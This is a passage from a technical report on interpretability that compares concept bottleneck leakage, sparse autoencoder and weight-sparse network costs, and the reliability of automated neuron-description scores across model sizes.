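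The named and unnamed parts also may not stay separate. Madsen and colleagues report that instruction tuning raised Steerling-8B's independence loss from 1.55 to 2.86, which means the two parts became more correlated. Concept contribution rose at the same time, from 0.876 to 0.893.

### What the remedies prevent and what they cost

The independence penalty in Steerling-8B detects only linear correlation between the named and unnamed parts. Madsen and colleagues consider this the right test because the output layer adds the parts together. However, the penalty adjusts only the unnamed part, so it does not remove extra information from the named scores.

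Replacing the model's concept values with the labelled ones gives better protection, but only while the replacement continues. Madsen and colleagues phase it out by the end of training because the model must rely on its own scores once it is in use. After that, little prevents the scores from picking up extra information.

Yes-or-no concepts let less information through. Rounding turns both 0.71 and 0.74 into 1, which removes the hidden information about species and lowers accuracy on this pair of birds from nearly perfect to 50%. Rounding also removes legitimate information, such as a score of 0.6 for a wing half hidden by a leaf. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* calls this method an ad hoc limit on information because it restricts how much each concept can carry without checking that what remains matches the concept's name.

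A long list of concepts leaves room for leakage even when each value is only yes or no. Seventeen yes-or-no values are enough to identify any token in Steerling-8B's vocabulary of 100,281. A model that misused 17 of its 33,732 concepts this way would get only 0.05% of them wrong, and noisy labels could easily hide that many errors.

Another option is to specify which concepts may influence which answers. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* takes this approach and reports less leakage. The designer must know the relevant connections beforehand, which is much harder for open-ended text than for identifying birds.

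All these remedies make the bottleneck stricter, and a strict bottleneck with an incomplete vocabulary has to lose performance. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) therefore argues that some leakage is often necessary. The argument is convincing if the aim is accuracy, but leakage undermines the purpose of named concepts, because users can no longer rely on what the names mean.

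### The residual as a disclosure

An open residual can achieve the same accuracy without corrupting the names. Calling it cheating is misleading, because its developers declare it and anyone with the model can calculate how much it adds to each token's score. If the vocabulary is inadequate, a large residual makes that visible, whereas leakage hides it behind plausible concept scores.

How much people can learn about the residual depends on what the developers report. An average can mislead, because a residual that supplies 12.4% overall might supply nothing for four tokens in five and 62% for the fifth. If the tokens at 62% were the ones that mattered most for safety, the average would give false reassurance. For the same reason, developers need to report the unnamed concepts separately, at least until someone has named and checked them.

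A fuller account would require comparing the loss of three models of the same size: one with all three parts, one without the residual, and one with only the named concepts. Each would have to be trained separately, because removing a part from a finished model also disrupts the parts trained with it. The named-only model would need yes-or-no concept scores or a leakage test, because its scores might otherwise encode the missing information. Repeating the comparison at several sizes would show whether the performance penalty that led Madsen and colleagues to keep the residual grows with scale.

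## Sparse dictionaries and sparse networks in larger models

A model limited to named concepts may perform worse because people chose the wrong concepts, or because any list of that length would have hurt performance as much. Researchers can separate these explanations by letting an algorithm choose the list. They can train a sparse autoencoder on a finished model, or train the network itself to be sparse. Neither method imposes a human vocabulary, so any loss comes from requiring a simple structure or from the method itself.

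### Encode, keep the largest, decode

The sparse autoencoder of Gao and colleagues rewrites an internal state x, which is a list of d numbers, in two lines:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder W_enc gives each of the n dictionary entries a score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder W_dec holds one direction per entry. The reconstruction x̂ is a constant b plus the sum of the k directions whose scores were kept, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to make the squared distance between x and x̂ small, and needs no labels.

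Earlier versions limited the number of active entries by penalizing the size of the scores, which also made every score too small. Fixing that number at k removes the need for the penalty.

A reconstruction can fail even when the dictionary is right, as the earlier example of three colours in two dimensions shows. If the dictionary entries are the three arrows and the scores are the positive readings, up to two of them, the decoder rebuilds pure red exactly. When red and green are both present, each scores only ½, so the reconstruction points in the right direction but is half as long as it should be. Doubling the scores would correct the mixture but make the pure colours twice as long as they should be.

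The substitution test measures how much such errors affect the model's predictions. Researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace the state at one layer with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers on that reconstruction, and record how much the prediction loss rises.

### The GPT-4 dictionary

Gao and colleagues fitted dictionaries to GPT-2 small, an early language model, and to a series of increasingly large models that shared GPT-4's design, ending with GPT-4. For the GPT-4 series, they used the state five sixths of the way through the network. They trained their largest dictionary, which had 16 million entries, on 40 billion tokens.

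Inserting this dictionary into GPT-4 raised its loss as much as a tenfold cut in compute would. The reducible loss therefore rose by about 24% if the scaling exponent is 0.093, or about 41% if it is 0.15. The test replaced the state at only one layer, and describing the whole network would require dictionaries at many layers.

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024), the announcement of this work, suggests that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of entries. The scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 dictionaries gives an idea of what those entries would achieve. It predicts the reconstruction error as a share of the error from always guessing the average state:

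error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the number of entries n grows. The second is a floor that depends only on k, the number of active entries.

| Entries in the dictionary | Error with 32 active | Error with 256 active |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 47% | 36% |
| 16.8 million | 30% | 21% |
| 1 billion | 25% | 18% |
| 1 trillion | 22% | 17% |
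| No limit | 20% | 17% |

The rows from a billion upwards are long extrapolations. If the curve holds, a trillion entries would barely improve on 16.8 million with 256 active, and the remaining error would still affect predictions. Gao and colleagues found that the added loss falls as a power of the reconstruction error when k is fixed, so some added loss remains if the error never reaches zero. They had not expected the error to level off above zero, and suggest that part of the internal state may be unstructured noise, which no dictionary compresses well.

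Training compute also rises quickly with dictionary size. The number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of entries, and the encoder scores every entry on every token. By that rule, a billion entries would take about 850 times the compute of 16.8 million, with each entry receiving about a quarter as many tokens. Gao and colleagues note that the rule must eventually stop holding, because each entry would have almost no training data.

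The result closest to this report's question comes from their series of models. With 32 active entries, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and adding entries reduced the error more slowly. A dictionary of fixed size therefore describes a smaller share of a larger model's internal state.

This doesn't establish that the loss in performance grows too. A larger model may have more features active at once, so holding k at 32 may make the constraint stricter as models grow. The same percentage error may also reduce performance more in one model than in another. The tenfold compute figure is for GPT-4 alone, so it can't show a trend.

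### Why dictionaries stay incomplete

One reason is that training minimizes total error, and adding an entry for a rare concept can reduce that error less than slightly improving the entry for a common one. Suppose one concept appears once in 10,000 tokens and another once in 100 million, and both contribute equally to the state when present. Reducing the error on the common concept by 0.1% then lowers total error ten times as much as adding an entry for the rare one.

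Many entries also stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues report that Templeton and colleagues trained a dictionary of 34 million entries in 2024, and only 12 million stayed in use. Changes to the training method reduced the unused share to 7% in the 16-million-entry GPT-4 dictionary, compared with up to 90% in tests without those changes.

But researchers usually count an entry as unused if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. A working entry for a concept that appears once in 100 million tokens would be counted as unused about nine times out of ten. The same training method adjusts entries that look unused so that they explain leftover error, which could turn some of them into entries for more common concepts.

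Properties that vary continuously, such as the time of day, pose another difficulty. Suppose a model represents the time as a point on a circle. Four entries, one for each direction along each axis, can describe every point exactly if two can be active together. If only one can be active, the dictionary needs separate entries for different times around the circle. Ten evenly spaced entries leave about 3% of the squared length unexplained, and 100 leave about 0.03%.

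On a circle, returns diminish so quickly that further entries soon reduce error more elsewhere. But on a curved surface with 20 dimensions, ten times as many entries would reduce the error by only about a fifth, so a dictionary could keep adding finer versions of one common family while rare concepts went without an entry. How much this happens in large models depends on how many such families they contain and on their shapes.

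None of these gaps requires a concept that people lack, since rare orchids and times of day already have names. The gaps are therefore weak evidence that a model's knowledge can't be put into human terms.

### A test with a known dictionary

Nobody knows the correct dictionary for GPT-4, so it is hard to tell whether the algorithm caused a poor reconstruction. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model whose correct dictionary is known. It has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each layer's MLP, the part that processes each token's state separately, has 8,192 neurons. Only the eight most active neurons stay on for any token, so the MLP's output is exactly a sum of eight known directions.

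They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer's MLP output, with 8,192 entries, eight of them active at a time. A perfect dictionary of that size and sparsity existed, but the autoencoder didn't find it. Its reconstruction error was only 3.8%, yet the similarity between each true direction and the closest entry averaged 0.465, on a scale where 1 means identical. Random directions would score about 0.24 in a space of this size.

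A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input. It did better, with an error of 1.0% and an average similarity of 0.709. The input probably helps because many different sums of eight directions give nearly the same output, so the output alone isn't enough to determine which sum the network used.

This model had a lossless sparse description, so all of the autoencoder's error came from the method's limits. Some of GPT-4's tenfold loss in effective compute may have the same cause. We can't estimate how much from the small model because, unlike GPT-4, it was built to have a sparse solution.

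Another way to avoid reconstruction error is to use the network's own neurons as the dictionary, since the original model then runs unchanged. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons in ordinary language models are as sparse a set of features as the entries of sparse autoencoders. Sparsity alone does not show that people can describe the neurons.

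### The price of few active neurons

Building sparsity into training does cost performance, and Korznikov and colleagues measured how much by training 35 models with different MLP widths and numbers of active neurons. The sparse model used in the dictionary test had MLPs eight times as wide as those of an ordinary model with the same loss. In their fit, loss is proportional to

M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

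where M is the MLP's width relative to the length of the internal state and K is the number of active neurons. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLP 2.3 times wider compensates for it. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that very sparse transformers may not have to sacrifice performance.

The same fit is less favourable if the number of active neurons stays fixed while the network widens. If all neurons in the unrestricted models are counted as active, a limit of eight raises the loss by about 5% (0.08 nats) in the narrowest models and 12% (0.15 nats) in the widest. The models differed in size only in the width of their MLPs. Nearly a quarter of the neurons in the widest and sparsest model were never used, so better training might reduce the increase. Still, the pattern resembles the result for GPT-4's dictionaries, where a fixed number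 of active entries also became more restrictive in larger models.

### Networks with few connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* restricts the connections between neurons much more than the neurons' activity. After each training step, the procedure sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The OpenAI researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations.

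For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that can still do the task when everything else is frozen at its average activity. The circuit for closing a string with the correct single or double quotation mark has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes the two types, and a later component copies the type to the end of the string. A programmer would immediately recognise these concepts, which the model learned without being given them.

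A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested. It represents depth as the strength of a signal averaged over all the text so far. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a wrong answer, which it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that the circuit also reflects something about how they work.

Widening these models lowered their loss and made their circuits smaller, while training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Whether these models become less legible as they improve therefore depends on how they are improved, and frontier developers increase both size and data.

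The researchers estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this is wasted arithmetic, because current processors handle full blocks of numbers far more efficiently than scattered ones. On one widely used chip, the units for full blocks are about 16 times as fast as the other units. Software that skipped multiplications by zero could avoid some of the waste, but the researchers say sparse networks can never match ordinary ones in hardware efficiency.

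The compute figure thus combines the compute needed for a simpler network with the compute lost by running it on unsuitable hardware, but it is still an obstacle. The researchers have been unable to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while preserving interpretability, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. Leo Gao, the paper's first author, wrote in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the method comes "at a terrible cost", which he accepts because it makes the circuits so clean.

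### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

A circuit can do a task even if the full network doesn't rely on it. Freezing the other units at their averages changes the conditions under which the circuit works, and the search for the smallest circuit favours any shortcut that still gives the right answer. The original researchers checked for this by removing the circuits from the full model, which severely damaged performance on the tasks. They concede that the circuits don't meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, which requires that the result stay the same when values with the same supposed meaning are swapped, or when supposedly irrelevant units take any of their usual values.

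Jacob Drori's *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the extracted circuits don't match the model's "true computations". If he is right, the improvement with width comes partly from the search finding smaller circuits, which doesn't necessarily mean people can understand the model better.

Sparse dictionaries can mislead in the same way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests a transcoder that spans several layers on a small logical network whose workings are known. The transcoder could replace a chain of steps with a sum of single steps. Its output still matched the network's behaviour, so a substitution test alone wouldn't have revealed the error.

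Two studies from July 2026 continued this work. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used models with about 416 million parameters that predict steps in formal mathematical proofs. The five versions ranged from an ordinary network to one with 90% of its weights set to zero. These networks are larger than most in the field, but the constraint is milder, since even the sparsest version keeps about 42 million weights. As the title indicates, conclusions about circuits depend on how the circuits are extracted and compared.

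*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* studies single weights without first choosing a task or circuit. It removes one weight at a time, records where the model's predictions change, and tests whether a short description can identify such places in new text. In the strictest version of the test, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights passed in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Sparse training increased the share that passed, but most non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable description.

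### The ParityTransformer

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, tried to make built-in sparsity practical. Their ParityTransformer has a sparse dictionary in front of every MLP, so the MLP receives only the few active entries. Learned dictionaries at every layer would need much more memory. In their comparison, adding them increased a network from 1.3 billion parameters to at least 4.5 billion.

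The ParityTransformer calculates the direction of each dictionary entry from the entry's number, written in binary, instead of storing the dictionary. Each coordinate of the direction depends on certain digits, and is positive if they contain an even number of ones and negative otherwise. Entry 5 is 101 in binary, so a coordinate that depends on the first and third digits is positive, while one that depends only on the first digit is negative. With well-chosen sets of digits, millions of these directions are nearly perpendicular to one another. The encoder searches through groups of entries instead of scoring every one.

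Only the directions are fixed before training. Their meanings are learned during training, so the network can use entry 5 for whatever improves its predictions. Information can also bypass the MLPs, because the attention layers, which move information between tokens, still use the full internal state.

Mack and colleagues trained the model at two sizes and compared each version with an ordinary network of the same design and nearly the same final loss. They estimate that training their model takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an ordinary one. Multiplying the extra text by the extra time per token gives a figure for each size.

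| | Smaller pair | Larger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 205 million | 1.3 billion |
| Training text, ordinary model | 2.13 billion tokens | 3.0 billion tokens |
| Training text, ParityTransformer | 20 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |
| Final loss, ordinary model | 3.135 | 2.828 |
| Final loss, ParityTransformer | 3.158 | 2.808 |
| Ratio of training text | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Ratio of time per token | 1.47 | 1.22 |
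| Combined cost | 14 times | 8 times |

The penalty is smaller for the larger ParityTransformer, and the true difference between the two sizes is, if anything, greater than measured. The smaller model finished with a slightly higher loss than its counterpart and would have needed even more text to match it, while the larger model finished with a slightly lower loss than its counterpart.

However, the smaller ParityTransformer was also trained for longer relative to its size, on about 98 tokens per parameter compared with 15 for the larger one. Progress slows late in training, so much of the smaller model's training text may have produced only small gains. The larger model might show a similar penalty if it were trained on as many tokens per parameter.

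The ordinary models may also be poor baselines. The larger one was trained on only 2.3 tokens per parameter, so a smaller ordinary model trained on more text might have reached the same loss with less compute. Using such a baseline would raise the compute-equivalent cost, probably more for the larger pair. The cost may fall as models grow, but these four runs don't establish that.

The ParityTransformer's MLPs use its dictionary entries, which is an advantage over a dictionary fitted afterwards. Mack and colleagues cite findings that sparse autoencoders with random directions or activations could match fully trained ones on several common tests. In their own tests, changing the model's answers took fewer edits to ParityTransformer entries than to those of a sparse autoencoder. But the ParityTransformer's entries scored lower on how well a language model could describe them, so forcing the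 network to use a dictionary didn't make the dictionary easier to understand.

### From the model's dictionary to a human one

For a given length and number of active entries, a list chosen by people can't reconstruct a model's states better than the best possible list. Steerling-8B's library of named concepts has 33,732 entries, which is close to the length of the dictionaries in the first row of the GPT-4 table. Even though the entries in those dictionaries were chosen to fit GPT-4's states, they leave 36% to 47% of the variation unexplained, depending on how many entries are active. Human concepts chosen for other reasons would probably leave more.

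That result makes it implausible that anyone could translate an existing frontier model into a library of this size without substantial loss. Like a low completeness score, the result is much weaker evidence about a model trained with the library in place, because such a model can learn states that the library describes well. The sparse autoencoder also doesn't find the best possible dictionary, so even for GPT-4, a better dictionary could have a lower error.

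A low substitution loss wouldn't show that human concepts are sufficient either, because a dictionary could have no loss and still explain nothing. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited entries could reconstruct every state perfectly with a single active entry, by having a separate entry for each possible state.

Larger models need more dictionary entries, but this is similarly ambiguous, because the extra entries could represent things people can name, such as towns and plants, or distinctions that have no name.

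Gao and colleagues ran one experiment that comes closer. They automatically generated short word patterns to explain the entries of GPT-2 small dictionaries. They then used these patterns to predict when each entry would be active, rebuilt the internal state from the predictions, and measured the model's loss. The loss was lower than with a description based only on pairs of neighbouring tokens, and it was lower still for dictionaries with more entries and fewer active at a time.

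But fewer active entries make the reconstruction worse. The setting that made the entries easier to explain therefore increased the loss from using the dictionary, so legibility and performance conflicted, at least for explanations this simple.

Researchers could measure more directly how much the constraint reduces performance by repeating the same experiment with better explanations and at several model sizes. The increase in loss from the original model to the full dictionary would include the effects of the algorithm's failures. The further increase when written explanations determine the scores would measure how much performance depends on something the explanations don't capture. If only the first increase grew with model size, better dictionaries might be enough, but if the second grew as well, the problem would be putting the entries into words.

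## Whether neurons and features are harder to describe in larger models

The claim that larger models are harder to describe comes mainly from an experiment OpenAI published in 2023. Newer methods give much better descriptions, but no study appears to have used them to repeat the comparison across model sizes. The descriptions' scores also depend so heavily on the test that a change in score may have little to do with the model.

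### How automated description works

Large models have far too many neurons and features for people to describe by hand, so researchers use other language models to do it. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure that most later work follows. Researchers run the model they want to study on a large amount of text and record where a particular neuron is most active. A second model, the explainer, receives those passages with the neuron's activity at each token and writes a short description of the neuron. A third model then uses the description to predict where the neuron is active in further text, and the explanation score measures how good those predictions are.

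In the original test, called simulation, the third model predicts how strong the activity is at every token. The score is the correlation between its predictions and the true values, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduced two tests that take less compute, detection and fuzzing. Guessing scores about 0.5 on either.

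Suppose the description is "positions in American football" and the passage is "The tight end caught the ball". In simulation, the model has to predict high activity on "tight end" and low activity elsewhere. In detection, it only has to predict whether the passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it is given the passage with some tokens marked and has to determine whether they fit the description.

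The tests can disagree about the same description. One feature of Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, had a description about verbs that link a subject to further information. The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because it identified the right kind of word but not the contexts in which the feature responds to it. A description of web addresses that contain search queries scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the simulating model couldn't predict which part of the address would activate the feature. When Paulo and colleagues compared the tests with human ratings, fuzzing agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

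### The 2023 experiment

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and to simulate their activity from those descriptions. The descriptions scored only about 0.15 on average. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

They also varied the size of the three models one at a time. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise the result in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, writing that scores "plummet" as the model under study grows. OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, also reports that the method works poorly for larger models, and suggests that their later layers may be harder to explain.

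The explainer stayed the same while the model under study grew. More capable explainers scored higher, and even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores may therefore have fallen because the neurons became too hard for GPT-4 to explain, rather than because human concepts could no longer describe them.

OpenAI says some neurons may represent concepts people don't understand or have no words for. But it also says a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which can lower the score even if each of them has a name. Suppose a neuron is rarely active, and responds equally often and equally strongly to four unrelated topics. If the description covers one topic perfectly and omits the others, the correlation is the square root of one quarter, or 0.5. With ten topics it is 0.32.

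Single neurons may also be the wrong thing to describe. Bills and colleagues searched one layer of the network for directions whose activity a short description could predict. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search selected directions for their high scores, so we can't conclude that most of the layer is easy to describe. But the neurons' low scores understate how much of the layer people could describe.

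### What better explainers changed

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 MLP neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron, they generated 25 candidate descriptions and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activity on text that hadn't been used to generate them. On a sample of 100 neurons, the descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for those written by a human expert.

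This score is about four times the 2023 average, although the model has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. Much of the improvement comes from the scoring, so the higher score doesn't mean the larger model is easier to describe. Choi and colleagues had trained their own simulator for the task. When they used an ordinary language model instead, the same descriptions scored 0.38 and the expert's scored 0.34. They warn that a specially trained simulator may give higher scores for patterns in the wording that mean nothing to people. The two studies also used different texts to find the neurons' strongest activations.

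The newer results cast doubt on the suggestion that later layers cause scores to fall as models get larger. Choi and colleagues found that scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 of Llama and then rose. Paulo and colleagues found that features in Gemma 2 9B scored lowest in the earliest layers, and that scores changed little after the first few layers. If scores don't fall steadily with depth, the greater depth of larger models is a poor explanation for a fall with model size.

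### Features and larger dictionaries

The features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary should be easier to describe than neurons that respond to several things. Paulo and colleagues compared the two in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to write the descriptions and score them. To make the comparison fairer, they counted only the most active neurons at each token.

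| What the description is for | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, dictionary of 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, dictionary of 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 32 most active neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dictionary of 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 most active neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 |

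Features scored much higher than neurons in both models. In Llama, descriptions of neurons were hardly better than random ones. The larger Gemma dictionary scored slightly higher than the smaller one, which is encouraging because larger models need larger dictionaries. However, the two models are nearly the same size, so the results can't show whether scores change with model size.

Better explainers improved scores only up to a point. The median fuzzing score was 0.70 for descriptions by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 0.76 for the 70-billion-parameter model, and 0.75 for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human. The human still did better than Claude on simulation, scoring 0.36 to Claude's 0.30. If scores really are levelling off, a weak explainer is no longer the main reason for low scores on models of this size. The remaining errors could come from the test, the few examples the explainer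 receives, or features that no short phrase describes well.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) also reports better results with larger models, but these are the models that write and evaluate the descriptions. The comparison changed only the explainer and used features from one model, Gemma 2 2B. The main measure, clarity, runs from 0 to 1. A language model writes new passages that fit the description, and clarity measures how reliably these activate the feature more than ordinary text does. Clarity rose from 0.39 with a 1-billion-parameter explainer to 0.61 with GPT-4o. This supports the concern about the fixed explainer in the 2023 experiment, but doesn't show how the size of the model under study affects the result.

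Puri and colleagues found that features were harder to describe in larger dictionaries, the opposite of what Paulo and colleagues concluded. When the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 65,000 features, clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46, and two other measures of how well descriptions matched features also fell. They suggest that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes it harder for the explainer to say exactly what each feature responds to.

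One of their examples shows how the tests could produce this disagreement. A feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". This description does well in a test against random passages, because almost none of them mention any kind of belt. But passages written to fit the description may be about trousers or car engines, and these don't activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random passages can't reveal such errors, and expect the problem to grow as dictionaries become larger and their features more specific.

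Better wording could fix this error, since "under someone's belt" is a familiar expression. A lower score for a larger dictionary may therefore mean that its features need longer or more careful descriptions, not that people lack the concepts.

### A test with people instead of language models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, avoided the problem of a fixed explainer by testing people directly. More than 1,900 participants gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units from nine image classifiers. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a unit very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two further images activated it more.

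Participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the results hardly differed between models. The classifiers had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. Some were trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million, and their accuracy on a standard test ranged from about 60% to 85%. None of the newer models was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, and the most recent designs were slightly harder to understand.

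Zimmermann and colleagues saw two reasons to expect single units to be easier to understand in larger models trained on more data. Models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and a larger network has room to give each feature its own unit. They found no sign that more data or a larger network made units easier to understand. They also found that units did not become much harder to understand, which is some evidence against the view that greater capability by itself makes a network's units unrecognisable.

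But the largest classifier was only 13 times the size of the smallest, and Llama 3.1 8B is about 90 times larger than the largest. No later study appears to have repeated the experiment on much larger vision models. The task was also easy, because it used the images with the most extreme activations. When Zimmermann and colleagues used images with less extreme activations, performance fell sharply.

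Recognising a pattern is also easier than naming it. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that the participants worked without written descriptions. Someone could learn from the examples to recognise a texture that has no name. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether people could learn a model's concepts than of whether an existing vocabulary contains them.

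### How reliable the scores are

Many tests of a neuron's description focus on the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that raters who see only these inputs can judge whether the description fits them, but not whether other inputs that fit the description also activate the neuron. If the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly are all pictures of dogs, "animal" fits every one of them, even if the neuron never responds to cats.

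*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng) found that a neuron's strongest activations account for only a very small share of its causal effect, and that weaker activations often come from very different inputs. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, an explainer given the strongest activations of one language model feature described it as standing for buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. A broader sample showed that the feature also responded to "buff" and to the television character Buffy. The broader description raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95.

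The selection of test examples probably explains part of the contrast between the two studies of Llama 3.1 8B. Choi and colleagues tested descriptions of its neurons mostly on the strongest activations and obtained good scores, whereas Paulo and colleagues sampled ten levels of activation equally and found descriptions of neurons nearly useless. The studies also used different explainers and scoring methods, which may account for some of the difference.

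In some test data, a simple rule can earn a high score without using the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public library of features. The passages that activated a feature were usually centred on the token with the highest activity. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979, while the language models that had used the descriptions scored 0.838.

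Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, because Neuronpedia doesn't store them. When Chen assumed that the marks were at random positions in the passages that didn't activate the feature, the rule's score fell to 0.880. The data from the 2023 experiment allow a similar shortcut, because the five passages with the strongest activations are listed first. Predicting activity throughout these five passages and nowhere else gives a correlation of 0.227 on a sample of 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160.

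The language models may not have used the shortcut in the data. GPT-4 was not given the order of the passages. In the tests by Paulo and colleagues, random descriptions scored 0.51, which would be surprising if the scoring model had answered mainly from the position of the marks. Chen also built new passages in which the peak could be anywhere. On these, a commercial scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it was clearly using the descriptions. But it had scored 0.478 for the same features on the stored passages. Its ranking of the features was similar on both sets, and Chen found no proof that the shortcut had changed the ranking.

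These findings matter for trends with model size because a shortcut can raise scores more in some models than in others. For example, a feature might be active only on the middle token of each 17-token passage. By Chen's formula, always predicting activity on that token alone gives a perfect simulation score if the activity is equally strong in every passage, and a score of 0.70 if its standard deviation is as large as its average. If larger models had features that responded to fewer tokens or varied less in strength, scores could rise even if the descriptions were no better. A fair comparison across sizes would therefore need the same test with shuffled descriptions for every model.

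Dictionary scores also need to be compared with a control in which there is little to describe. Heap and colleagues, cited by Chen, found that these metrics give good scores even to dictionaries fitted to transformers with random weights. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model learned a human concept, since a feature can be easy to describe just because it responds to a common word in the input.

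### What a falling score would say about constraint cost

Unless the new errors came from concepts that have no name, a fall in explanation scores would not support the view that human concepts become more limiting as AI systems become more capable. A better test than the 2023 one would use stronger explainers for larger models. If scores then stayed level, the earlier fall was probably due to the explainer. If they still fell, researchers would need to check whether longer descriptions or a better dictionary solved the problem.

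An average score also counts every feature equally, so a thousand unnamed features could lower it even if the model would perform almost as well without them.

Bills and colleagues had a measure that comes closer to the cost. They replaced a neuron's activity with the values simulated from its description and recorded how much the model's predictions changed. They compared this with the change from fixing the neuron at its average activity:

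ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activity) / (change with average activity)

A score of 1 means that the description preserves the neuron's entire effect on the predictions, and 0 means that it does no better than the average. This score takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they considered a reasonable substitute.

Later evidence casts doubt on that substitution. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests whether changing a neuron has the effect its description implies. For instance, if a neuron represents years, replacing its value with the one it had for another year should change how the model completes "The year after 2000 is". Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions contained many errors, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

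High correlations also leave a lot unexplained. The average of 0.61 for Llama's neurons means that the predictions can account for about 37% of the variation, which is the square of the correlation. If someone ran the model on simulated values for all its neurons at once, the errors could accumulate from layer to layer, and the damage might be severe even if each description were quite good on its own.

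Explanation scores, like completeness scores, come from models that were free to learn their own features. The scores could fall as models get larger even if training with a vocabulary of human concepts reduced the performance of larger models no more than that of smaller ones.

Some features may also remain easy to describe in very capable models because their effects on the output are simple, even if what activates them is not. Paulo and colleagues argue that to predict when a feature is active, a description has to approximate all the computation that leads up to it, which is difficult when the model is doing a difficult task. One feature in Gemma 2 9B had no simple description in terms of its inputs, but strengthening it made the model produce words about reputation. On average, features with low fuzzing scores were slightly easier to describe by their effects than features with high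 scores. A test based only on inputs would count such features as hard to describe, even though people already have words for their effects.

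## Whether stronger models' concepts move towards or away from human ones

How well a fixed vocabulary of human concepts suits stronger models depends on whether their own concepts become more or less like human ones. One well-known conjecture is that, as models get stronger, their concepts first move towards human ones and then away from them.

### The curve from clear to alien concepts

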